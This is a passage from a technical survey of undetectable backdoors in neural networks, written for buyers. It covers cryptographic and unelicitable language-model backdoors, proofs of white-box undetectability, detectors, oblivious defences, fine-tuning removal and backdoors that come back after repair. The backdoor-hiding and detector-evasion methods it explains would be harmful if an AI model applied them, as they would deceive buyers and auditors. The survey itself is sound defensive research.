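The theorem doesn't cover all fine-tuning. The proof works only if each copy outputs exactly 0 or 1. Most current models output graded probabilities, so a small change in one copy would usually shift the combined output slightly. The error must also depend on the weights only through the model's answers, which excludes weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights directly. The theorem also doesn't cover pruning, random noise added to many weights at once, or replacement of the last layer, which counts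 the votes.

A network protected in this way would also look suspicious in a fine-tune-and-detect audit, because its error on the buyer's data would never fall. A sensible attacker would protect only the signature check and let the rest of the model learn normally. The informal argument about the check is therefore more worrying for a buyer than the theorem about whole networks.

### Language-model backdoors that testers can't set off

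*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) brought cryptographic backdoors to language models. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues write the backdoor directly into the weights and claim that it is unelicitable under white-box access, meaning that no efficient search can make the model misbehave, even if the searcher can read every weight.

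Such a backdoor would defeat any audit that has to provoke bad behaviour, including trigger inversion, self-feeding and the last step of Microsoft's scanner. The auditor may still notice something unusual in the weights. Eggen and colleagues say the construction does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

Kaneko proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples can't get this kind of protection. If training on a set of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many examples of the same kind can run the same training to get a trigger recogniser. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also have been too hard for the attacker's model.

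Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and half of all sequences were triggers. In the easier case, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the backdoored models separated triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the harder case, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models scored about 50% on new sequences, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples.

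The result gives a buyer less protection than it seems to. The defender in the proof has labelled examples of triggers, which a buyer lacks. Kaneko also tried to generate examples by trigger inversion, which worked fairly well for triggers combining up to eight phrases, but the search relied on knowing which response the attacker wanted. More importantly, a dishonest vendor isn't limited to poisoned examples and can write to the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did.

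Recent detectors that examine a model's weights have done well on simpler backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes one that searches for trigger words. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the tokens that fine-tuning had affected most. The backdoored models' hidden behaviour was to write code that sent web requests to the wrong host. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40.

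However, it found none of the backdoors in low-rank adapters, and Bulut could not show that it did better than a short script reading the same page. Both methods look for words that the vendor's training made important, and the backdoors in both studies had ordinary trigger phrases. A cryptographic check doesn't have to depend on any particular word, so these detection rates don't apply to it. If the buyer has the base model, comparing the weights should show that the vendor changed something, even if nobody can work out what the change does.

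### What 10,000 clean tests establish

A buyer might hope to make up for these gaps with more testing. Suppose the bank runs 10,000 past applications through its loan model and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share $p$ of such applications, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.03\%.$$

The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on no more than about 3 in 10,000 applications of this kind. After $n$ tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

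The tests must be independent and must resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. This is easy to get wrong with face recognition. If the 10,000 tests are photographs of only 500 people, they provide much less evidence about how many people the model fails to recognise than photographs of 10,000 people would. If the 500 people were chosen at random and the model recognises them all, the upper limit on the share of affected people is about 0.6%.

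The calculation does not apply to an input that the vendor chooses. The bank's past applications contain no valid signatures, so the model would give the same 10,000 answers with or without the backdoor. If the bank estimated the chance of such a backdoor at 1 in 1,000 before the test, its estimate should be the same afterwards.

More applications of the same kind wouldn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version of their backdoor that uses a secret checksum instead of a signature, and they suggest a length of 2,048 bits. The chance that a given application passes such a checksum by accident is $2^{-2048}$, or less than 1 in $10^{616}$. The company that planted the backdoor can alter any application to pass.

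## Backdoors proved undetectable from the weights

Reading a loan model's weights can expose a signature check, but it provably doesn't help detect some other backdoors. Each proof covers a particular kind of network and compares backdoored models with a particular kind of clean model. Many buyers are in situations that none of the proofs cover.

### Comparing two ways of making a model

The proofs compare an honest vendor, who starts from random numbers and trains a network, with a dishonest vendor, who does much the same but plants a backdoor. Since both processes depend on chance, each gives a probability distribution over the weights the vendor could deliver. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if an auditor who sees every weight can't tell the two distributions apart.

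*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* expresses this as a game. Someone tosses a fair coin, picks the honest or the dishonest vendor accordingly, and gives the auditor the model. The auditor may know exactly how the attack works, but not the attacker's random choices. If $T$ is the auditor's true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the chance of a correct guess is

$$\tfrac12 T+\tfrac12(1-F)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(T-F).$$

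The distinguishing advantage measures how much better the auditor does than a coin toss. The proofs show that this advantage shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

Computational hiding limits only efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. A slower test might still find the backdoor. Statistical hiding limits every test, however slow. If $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of the honest and dishonest vendors' weights, the highest advantage that any test can reach is the total variation distance,

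$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\int|p(w)-q(w)|\,dw.$$

If this distance is 0.01, no test has an advantage above 0.01, even on an unlimited computer.

Either kind of proof covers the whole fine-tune-and-detect audit, because fine-tuning a model on clean data and then running a detector is an efficient test of the delivered weights that the buyer can run without any secret. This holds whether the buyer scans before fine-tuning, after it, or both. Undetectability alone doesn't determine whether the backdoor still works after fine-tuning.

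### A hidden direction in random numbers

Several of the proofs rely on a problem called Sparse PCA. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which data vary most. In the Sparse PCA problem, an auditor receives $t$ lists of $d$ numbers and has to decide which of two distributions produced them:

$$y_j\sim N(0,I)\qquad\text{or}\qquad y_j\sim N(0,\,I+\theta vv^{\top}).$$

In the first case, all the numbers are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. In the second, the lists vary more along one secret direction $v$, where the variance is $1+\theta$. The direction has length 1 and is sparse, with only $k$ of its $d$ entries nonzero. In a neural network, each list can be the weights leading into one neuron.

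Suppose there are 10,000 lists of 10,000 numbers, the secret direction uses 100 entries, and $\theta=0.8$. An auditor who knew $v$ could measure the variance along it and easily tell 1.8 from 1, because the typical error would be only about 0.02. Without $v$, the obvious methods fail:

- Checking each entry separately doesn't work, because the extra variance is spread over 100 entries. Each has a variance of about 1.008, and the typical measurement error is 0.014.
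- Ordinary PCA doesn't work, because with so many directions to choose from, pure noise already produces one with a measured variance of about 4.
- Trying every set of 100 entries would work in principle, but there are more than $10^{241}$ such sets.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* assumes that no efficient test does much better than guessing when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$ and $\theta$ is small compared with $k\sqrt{(\log d)/t}$. The main evidence is that an efficient test that did much better than guessing would also solve the planted clique problem, which many researchers have tried and failed to solve efficiently.

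One can picture that problem as a party with $n$ guests, where each pair knows each other with probability one half. The host may have added a clique, a group of $k$ guests who all know one another. Among a million guests, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 40 members, so an exhaustive search would notice a somewhat larger one. But the known efficient algorithms need a clique with on the order of $\sqrt n$ members, here 1,000, as Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*.

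### Networks with one hidden layer

Goldwasser and colleagues proved the first white-box results in 2022, for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. That layer's weights are random, and training fits only what comes after it. The dishonest vendor runs the agreed training on the agreed data and tampers only with the random weights.

In the first kind of network, the hidden layer replaces negative sums with zero. Its weights follow $N(0,I)$ if the network has no backdoor and $N(0,I+\theta vv^{\top})$ if it has one, so detecting the backdoor is exactly the Sparse PCA problem.

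The second kind applies a cosine to each sum, a technique called Random Fourier Features. The backdoored weights cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers along a secret direction, a pattern called Gaussian pancakes. An auditor who knew the direction could see the layers, but from almost any other angle the weights look random. Telling backdoored weights from random ones without knowing the direction is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A typical lattice problem is to find two grid points that are very close together.

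The cosine network's answer is the sign of a weighted sum of features $c_i(x)$. The trigger is a small change to the input that flips the sign of nearly every feature, so for the altered input $x'$

$$\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x')\approx-\sum_i w_i\,c_i(x).$$

This holds for any output weights $w_i$, so a buyer who retrains only the output layer does not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether either backdoor survives gradient descent that also trains the random layer.

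The cosine backdoor has a weakness that the signature-based one lacks, because the same change works on every input. If a bank caught one altered loan application and had the original, it could subtract one from the other to get the key, then use the key to demonstrate the backdoor on any other application.

A customer who commissions a model can also prevent the attack. Hong and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof that the vendor trained the model as agreed, but this isn't enough if the vendor picks the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one dishonest server can't control the result.

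The cosine backdoor may give the vendor little power that others lack. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the vendor's. This doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software, so the attack doesn't require specialist cryptographic tools. They compared the weights and outputs of clean and backdoored models and found no evidence of a detectable difference. The experiment is weaker as a check on the proof, because the researchers used standard statistical tests and most of their models only approximated the distribution that the proof covers.

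*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks and to language models. It used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the models without a backdoor in the comparison must contain scrambled circuits. A buyer who ordered a standard network would probably notice that it had received something else.

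### Image classifiers that people actually use

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Wisconsin and Princeton, covers pre-trained image classifiers with many layers. Its attack changes only the final fully connected layers, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer.

Training produces one particular list of weights, which gives the proof no distribution of clean models to compare with. The researchers create one by adding random noise to the trained weights. If $w$ holds the original weights leading into a neuron, the corresponding weights in the two models are

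$$\text{clean reference: } w+\eta,\qquad \text{backdoored: } w+\eta+\xi s,$$

where $\eta$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, $s$ is a secret sparse direction, and $\xi$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. Subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$ turns the comparison into the Sparse PCA problem with $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The theorem is that, if Sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the noisy reference with more than a vanishing advantage. This holds even for an auditor who has the original weights.

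"Vanishing" means vanishing as the layers get wider. The theorem gives no figure for a layer of any particular width, and the researchers explain that the planted clique conjecture doesn't provide one.

They tested the attack on three networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and German traffic signs. ConvNet is a small custom network and ViT is a vision transformer. Each figure is an average over ten runs. The last column gives the attack success rate before and after the buyer fine-tuned the fully connected layers on a few hundred clean images.

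| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, original and backdoored | Attack success rate, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2%, 74.1% | 99.5%, over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8%, 78.3% | 93.5%, 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5%, 97.3% | 99.6%, over 99% |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1%, 85.2% | 75.5%, 71.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3%, 85.2% | 80.4%, 3.1% |
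| House numbers | ViT | 96.9%, 95.5% | 95.5%, 63.6% |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7%, 80.8% | 75.0%, 4.9% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4%, 87.4% | 60.8%, 21.9% |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0%, 97.6% | 70.8%, 56.2% |

The backdoor lowered the vision transformer's clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points, which a buyer would hardly notice. The other two networks lost between 6 and 9 points. These larger losses are a problem for the claim of undetectability, because measuring accuracy is also an efficient test. On CIFAR-10, the noisy reference version of ResNet-18 scored 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, and the backdoored version scored 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who flags every ResNet-18 that scores below 85% has an advantage of about 0.94.

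This ResNet-18 plainly lacks the property that the theorem guarantees in the limit of increasing width, though the theorem can still be true. A buyer who knows what accuracy a design normally reaches can check whether a network falls short of it, which is a useful test at least for the two networks with large accuracy losses.

The buyer should measure accuracy before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning quickly erases the drop in accuracy that hints at a backdoor. After one pass through the buyer's images, the CIFAR-10 ConvNet was back at 79.1% accuracy, close to the original's 80.2%, while its backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Fine-tuning almost removed the backdoor in two of the nine cases, but a buyer without the trigger can't tell which.

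Some of the attack's success would also occur without the backdoor. In the clean ConvNet for house numbers, the same trigger moved 28.6% of images into the target class.

### Three detectors against the noisy reference

The researchers ran three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy references for each row of the table above. Besides Neural Cleanse, they used FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger in the network's internal features, and UNICORN, which searches both the features and the image. The results cover 90 models of each kind in total.

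| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy references flagged | Mean advantage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage is 0.12, and even that overstates how well Neural Cleanse performed. The advantage is an absolute value, so settings where the detector flags more clean models than backdoored ones also raise the mean. With only ten models per group, a detector that flags 30% of models at random would average about 0.16. Overall, Neural Cleanse flagged backdoored and clean models equally often.

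FeatureRE flagged either every model or none in eight of the nine settings. UNICORN had an advantage of 0.50 in two settings, but it flagged fewer than a third of the backdoored models.

### Whether a noisy model counts as clean

Eggen and colleagues, also writing in May 2026, object that the clean reference is a copy of the original model with noise added, and that honest training doesn't produce weights with that distribution.

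The Wisconsin and Princeton researchers anticipated this and argue that a sound detector has to pass every model that behaves cleanly, however its weights were produced. The noisy copies behaved like the originals, with accuracy within 0.2 points and the same answer on between 97.2% and nearly 100% of inputs. A detector that rejects the backdoored model because of the noise would reject these harmless copies too.

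That is a fair requirement for a universal detector, but a buyer can relax it. Honest vendors have little reason to add noise to the last layers of a finished classifier, so a buyer loses almost nothing by rejecting models that contain it. The theorem leaves open whether an efficient test can recognise such noise in trained weights. A buyer who has the original model can subtract its weights to see the noise. This won't show whether the noise hides a backdoor, but the buyer can ask the vendor to explain it or use the original model.

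Eggen and colleagues built a backdoor that works without this noise. Any trained classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another, such as ships from trucks, and their attack strengthens one of these directions. A trigger then makes the network classify images from the first class as the second. Across 16 combinations of network and class pair, the attack succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images.

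The same triggers often worked on clean models too. The backdoor raised the trigger's success rate from 0% to 89% on a vision transformer for blood cells, but only from 91% to 95% for turning cars into trucks. Clean accuracy fell by up to nine points on ResNet-18 and up to three on the transformer.

Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. This is limited evidence that they are hard to detect, because each trigger works on only one class of images, and Neural Cleanse's basic search can miss such triggers. Pruning, limiting extreme weights and adding noise left every backdoor working on at least 35% of triggered images if the defender accepted at most a 5% loss of clean accuracy.

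Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. They explain that Goldwasser and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to their backdoor, because trained weights follow no known distribution and an auditor could estimate the direction that the attack strengthened. They still expect trained weights to be irregular enough to hide the change. The conjecture covers only buyers who have no clean models and can't train any, and nobody has linked it to a known hard problem.

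### A backdoor that no test can find

Bogdanov and colleagues, in work published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proved statistical hiding for some deep networks. The networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random normal numbers that compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ outputs, and nobody changes it during training.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences by very much.
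- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

The backdoor is a secret pattern $z$ that slightly changes any input it is added to. For any input $x$, the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$. The vendor can therefore alter an input with little effect on the output, which could matter in a system that is supposed to detect differences. The pattern can't be used to make the network assign an image to a class of the attacker's choice. Bogdanov and colleagues also propose a benign use, in which a vendor reveals the pattern to prove that it trained the model.

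The backdoor stays hidden because a random matrix that compresses its input this much already maps many patterns almost to zero, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest vendor chooses a pattern first, then draws a random matrix that maps it almost to zero. A search with unlimited computing power would find such patterns in an honest matrix too, so finding one doesn't prove that the vendor planted it. In the Sparse PCA problem, by contrast, the clean weights have no hidden direction.

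Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The researchers define the strength of the backdoor as

$$\frac{\text{smallest output difference an efficient outsider can find}}{\text{largest output difference the vendor gets with } z},$$

and it grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, divided by $\sqrt{nm}$ and by a factor for how much the later layers distort differences. A layer that compresses its input a hundredfold would limit every test to an advantage of around 0.1, with a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, in the vendor's favour.

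The guarantee is much weaker for the network that the researchers built, which compresses 784-pixel pictures of clothing to 256 numbers. For this network, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8.

A simple test can detect the backdoor with a small advantage. The backdoored matrix maps $z$ almost to zero, so its weights are slightly too small overall. In an honest matrix of this size, the squared weights sum to about 200,704, with a standard deviation of 634. In a backdoored matrix, the sum averages about 256 less. Flagging every matrix whose sum falls below the midpoint between the two averages gives an advantage of about 0.16, far too low to judge a single model. But a registry with 100 models from one vendor, each with its own backdoor, could add up their sums and reach an advantage of about 0.96, provided the vendor hadn't rescaled the weights.

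In separate experiments on single layers, the researchers planted much stronger backdoors than the theorem allows. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the secret pattern produced an output of size $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best pattern found by three search algorithms produced 0.03. A pattern that good is very unlikely to occur by chance, so an unlimited search could expose the tampering. The researchers think efficient tests might still fail, but they haven't proved it.

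Fine-tuning the later layers doesn't remove this backdoor. The first layer makes $x$ and $x+z$ nearly identical before they reach any later layer, so the outputs stay close as long as the later layers don't amplify differences enormously. The theorem doesn't cover a buyer who also trains the first layer. Even a small update there would probably overwhelm a difference as small as $10^{-10}$, though the researchers didn't test this.

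The second condition excludes many ordinary models. A ten-class classifier usually has to compress its features somewhere after the first layer, which completely erases some differences. The researchers therefore built a network that produces embeddings instead of class labels.

### Are the hard problems still hard?

The cosine backdoor's hiding depends on lattice problems. Bogdanov and colleagues need no such assumption to prove their hiding, but they do need one to show that outsiders can't find equally good patterns. They rely on learning with errors, or LWE. In LWE, someone has a secret list of numbers $s$ and publishes many equations of the form

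$$b=\langle a,s\rangle+e \pmod q,$$

where each $a$ is a random list and $e$ is a small error. Without the errors, school algebra would recover $s$. With them, nobody knows an efficient method.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-discovered quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two variants of LWE whose numbers have extra algebraic structure. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that these two problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. But the backdoor proofs use lattices without that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream systems that use either structured or unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results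 strengthen the case for the unstructured systems.

The amount of computation the new algorithm needs also helps explain why it doesn't carry over to unstructured lattices. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a later note in which Aaronson says this amount grows exponentially with a power of the lattice's rank. An unstructured lattice has the highest rank for its size, so the algorithm doesn't reduce the computation needed.

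If someone broke ordinary LWE, the proof that auditors can't detect the cosine backdoor might no longer hold, which would be good for buyers. The statistically hidden backdoor would stay just as hard to detect, but outsiders might be able to find patterns like the vendor's.

The two Sparse PCA results assume that the planted clique problem is hard. That assumption also looked sound on 21 September 2026, when Kunisky and Mao published faster algorithms for the problem. One finds groups as small as $0.332\sqrt n$ in about $n^{2.37}$ steps. Others find smaller groups but take more steps, for instance about $n^{4.2}$ for groups of $0.076\sqrt n$. All of them work on groups proportional to $\sqrt n$, where efficient algorithms already existed. For much smaller groups, Kunisky and Mao report that decades of effort have produced no efficient algorithm, and several broad classes of algorithm provably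 fail.

### Which buyers the proofs cover

| Result | Models | Clean models in the comparison | Assumption behind the hiding | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine network | One hidden layer with random weights | Same training, honest random numbers | Lattice problems | Survives retraining of the output layer; otherwise open |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second network | One hidden layer with random weights | Same training, honest random numbers | Planted clique | Open |
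| *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | The original with noise added | Planted clique | No guarantee; 3% to over 99% success in tests |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random, frozen first layer and later layers that preserve differences | Same training, honest first layer | None | Survives training of later layers, but no guarantee if the first layer changes |

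The firm with the office door would most likely buy a face recogniser whose layers are all trained, so only the proof for pre-trained classifiers could apply. Even that proof would require the vendor to supply a classifier with noise in its last layers and the firm to have no original to compare it with. The firm might still notice the drop in accuracy if it tested the model on arrival.

These results apply less directly to the firm's chatbot. None of the four proofs in the table covers a language model, and the obfuscation method that covers language models is impractical. Draguns and colleagues' backdoor targets language models, but it is not fully undetectable with white-box access.

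A customer who commissions a network with random layers is the most exposed, because the weights that hide the backdoor are the same kind an honest vendor would deliver. That customer also has the easiest protection, since they can supply the random layers themselves and check that the vendor used them unchanged.

If one of these proofs applies to a buyer's model and the buyer can't control the random numbers, a better detector won't help. The buyer can instead replace or retrain the affected layers, choose another vendor, or try to remove the backdoor without finding it.

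## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can make any backdoor harmless doesn't need to know whether a model contains one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this approach to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They prove that the approach works for some kinds of task, even against backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

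### Correcting answers with random queries

The idea goes back to 1980s work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of all sums wrong. Someone who needs 37 + 45 can pick a random number $u$, have the program compute $37+u$ and $45-u$, and then have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. After many repeats with new random $u$, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

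A vendor's errors aren't random, so correcting a purchased model takes more care. Suppose a bank's model sets interest rates from two figures about each applicant, scaled so that every application is a point in a circle of radius 1. The correct rate, in per cent, is

$$h(x_1,x_2)=10+4x_1+2x_2.$$

An applicant at $x^*=(0.1,\,0.2)$ should pay 10.8%, but a backdoor gives this applicant 3%.

The bank never queries the model at $x^*$. It draws a random point $x$ from the circle and a second point $x'$ on the line that runs from $x^*$ through $x$. Say $x=(0.4,\,0.6)$, at distance $r=0.5$ from $x^*$, and $x'=(0.25,\,0.4)$, at distance $r'=0.25$. The model $f$ correctly gives 12.8% and 11.8% for these points. A linear function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the bank can extend the line back to $x^*$:

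$$\lambda=\frac{r}{r-r'}=2,\qquad (1-\lambda)f(x)+\lambda f(x')=-12.8+23.6=10.8.$$

The bank repeats this with new pairs of points and takes the median. A few pairs may include other corrupted inputs and give absurd rates, but these hardly move the median.

Each of the two points, taken alone, must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the region. If the model is wrong on 1% of the region, each point has a 1% chance of hitting an error, wherever the vendor put the errors. For a model with $n$ inputs, the bank does this by drawing the distance $r'$ with density $n r'^{\,n-1}/t^n$, where $t$ is the length of the line from $x^*$ to the edge.

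Choosing the distance uniformly at random would put too many points near $x^*$. If the network takes 100 inputs and $x^*$ is at the centre of a ball, half of the second points would fall within half the radius, a region with $2^{-100}$ of the ball's volume. A vendor could corrupt that entire region with no measurable loss of accuracy. Randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples that combines a model's answers at points close to the input, has the same weakness against backdoors.

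### What the guarantee requires

The theorem for linear functions has three conditions:

- The inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes) inside a ball of radius 1.
- The correct answers lie within $\delta/20n$ of a linear function, possibly plus a constant, on at least 99% of inputs.
- The vendor's model is within $\delta/20n$ of the correct answers on at least 99% of inputs.

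The corrected answer then lies within $\delta$ of the linear function at every input, including one the attacker chose, except with negligible probability. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the backdoor works, so it also covers backdoors that use signature checks and those hidden in random weights.

By the calculation used earlier for the loan model, the bank can establish the third condition with 95% confidence if it tests 299 random applications and finds no excessive error. The first two conditions concern the world rather than the model, so the attacker can't influence them. To judge whether those conditions hold, the bank generally has to rely on what it already knows about its applicants.

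The procedure draws 320 pairs of points for each unit of a security parameter, and the chance of failure shrinks rapidly as that parameter grows. The number of queries doesn't depend on $n$, and the correction itself needs no labelled data. For linear functions, this saves little labelled data in practice. With 100 inputs and accurate labels, a bank could fit its own model using slightly more than 100 past loans, which is fewer than it needs to check the vendor's accuracy.

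The model must also be very accurate. In many dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to the edge, so $r$ and $r'$ are almost equal, $\lambda$ is large, and small errors grow. To guarantee a rate within 0.5 percentage points with 100 inputs, the bank needs a model that is accurate to 0.00025 points on 99% of applications. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the 0.5-point margin.

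Goldwasser and colleagues reduce both problems if the noise in the real data is harmless. The bank then compares the model's answers with some labelled examples to estimate and subtract any systematic bias. Ignoring constants, errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$, or roughly 63 instead of 100 in this example. A version for polynomials of degree $d$ multiplies errors by up to about $(nd^2)^d$, and they prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable without labelled data.

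One method for yes/no tasks builds a new model. Any function of $n$ yes/no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of inputs in some group are "yes". The buyer queries the vendor's model to find which parities have large weights, then estimates those weights from its own clean data. If every nonzero weight in the true function is large and the vendor's model is accurate enough, a backdoor can't change the list of parities. The new model therefore has practically the same distribution as it would if the vendor had been honest.

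This method covers shallow decision trees and could save a lot of work, because researchers conjecture that some of these functions are hard to learn efficiently from random examples alone. But it assumes that every combination of inputs is equally likely. For a tree five questions deep with 32 inputs, the theorem also requires the vendor's model to be wrong on at most about 1 in 37,000 combinations.

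No method of this kind can beat retraining on every task. If the correct answers follow no pattern, a model's answer to one input reveals nothing about the answer to another. Face recognition has patterns, but nobody has shown that they fit any of these theorems, and photographs are not spread evenly over a convex region. The paper contains no experiments and describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

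### Fine-tuning as a substitute

Fine-tuning can be applied to any trainable network, so most buyers will try it first. Unlike oblivious defence, it starts from the vendor's weights, so the result can depend on what the vendor put in them. Earlier results were mixed for Fine-Pruning and for fine-tuning against the provably hidden backdoors in image classifiers.

In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues make a broader comparison. They backdoored CLIP models and then fine-tuned them with low-rank adapters on 16 clean images per class. Before fine-tuning, the conventional backdoors all worked on at least 83% of triggered images. The table shows how well two of them still worked afterwards. The attacker had prepared the model either on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, or on other classes from the buyer's own dataset.

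| Buyer's dataset | BadNets, prepared on ImageNet | BadNets, prepared on buyer's dataset | BadCLIP, prepared on ImageNet | BadCLIP, prepared on buyer's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 4% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Flowers102 | 21% | 69% | 85% | 91% |
| Food101 | 40% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| OxfordPets | 57% | 79% | 91% | 80% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 64% | 83% | 74% | 68% |

BadNets weakened much more when the attacker had used unrelated images. BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP, mostly survived in both cases. Training the whole network might have removed more, but the study doesn't report that test for these attacks.

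As in earlier tests, you couldn't tell from clean accuracy which removals had worked. On Caltech101, with the attacker using ImageNet, the BadNets model, which had almost lost its backdoor, scored 93.4%, and the BadCLIP model, whose backdoor still worked, scored 95.0%.

Li and colleagues also built a dormant backdoor that fine-tuning activated. Its success rate rose from under 1% to over 99% on all five datasets, even when the attacker had used only ImageNet. In further tests on Caltech101, the rate stayed above 94% when they changed the optimiser, the learning rate or the fine-tuning method, including training the whole network. This backdoor was more reliable than the dormant attacks described earlier, but Li and colleagues were testing their own attack, and only on CLIP models.

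### Backdoors that come back

A backdoor may survive a repair that brings its attack success rate close to zero. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) repaired image classifiers with five published methods, then retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned within five passes through this data. Average attack success rates rose again to about 82% after repair with a pruning method and about 85% after repair with a fine-tuning method, both among the best available.

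Clean models given the same 1,000 images did not learn the backdoor nearly as well, so the repaired models must have kept something of it. Models repaired with the true trigger also resisted relearning the backdoor. In one group of these models, trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor's average success rate was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the retraining.

To find out why, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of its repaired version, $W_1$:

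$$W_t=(1-t)W_0+tW_1.$$

With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. With the true-trigger repair, the rate stayed very low until that share passed 80%. The ordinary repairs had apparently left the model too close to the backdoored one.

Retraining on triggered images is a harsher test than a buyer's normal updates, which wouldn't contain the trigger. But clean training alone revived the Poison-then-Hide backdoor after several repairs.

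Min and colleagues also propose a stronger repair, which reconstructs a likely trigger and pushes the weights further from the backdoored model. On the same CIFAR-10 models, the attack's success rate after retraining was only 4.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. They report a loss of accuracy of around two points, but in their Tiny ImageNet results it fell from 73.1% to 68.2%, and the attack recovered to a 7.5% success rate.

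An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the repaired model. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) left repaired models unchanged and searched for slightly altered triggers. After one fine-tuning defence, the original triggers worked on 4% of CIFAR-10 images on average. Altered triggers worked on 96% when the attacker could read the weights and on 75% when it could only query the model.

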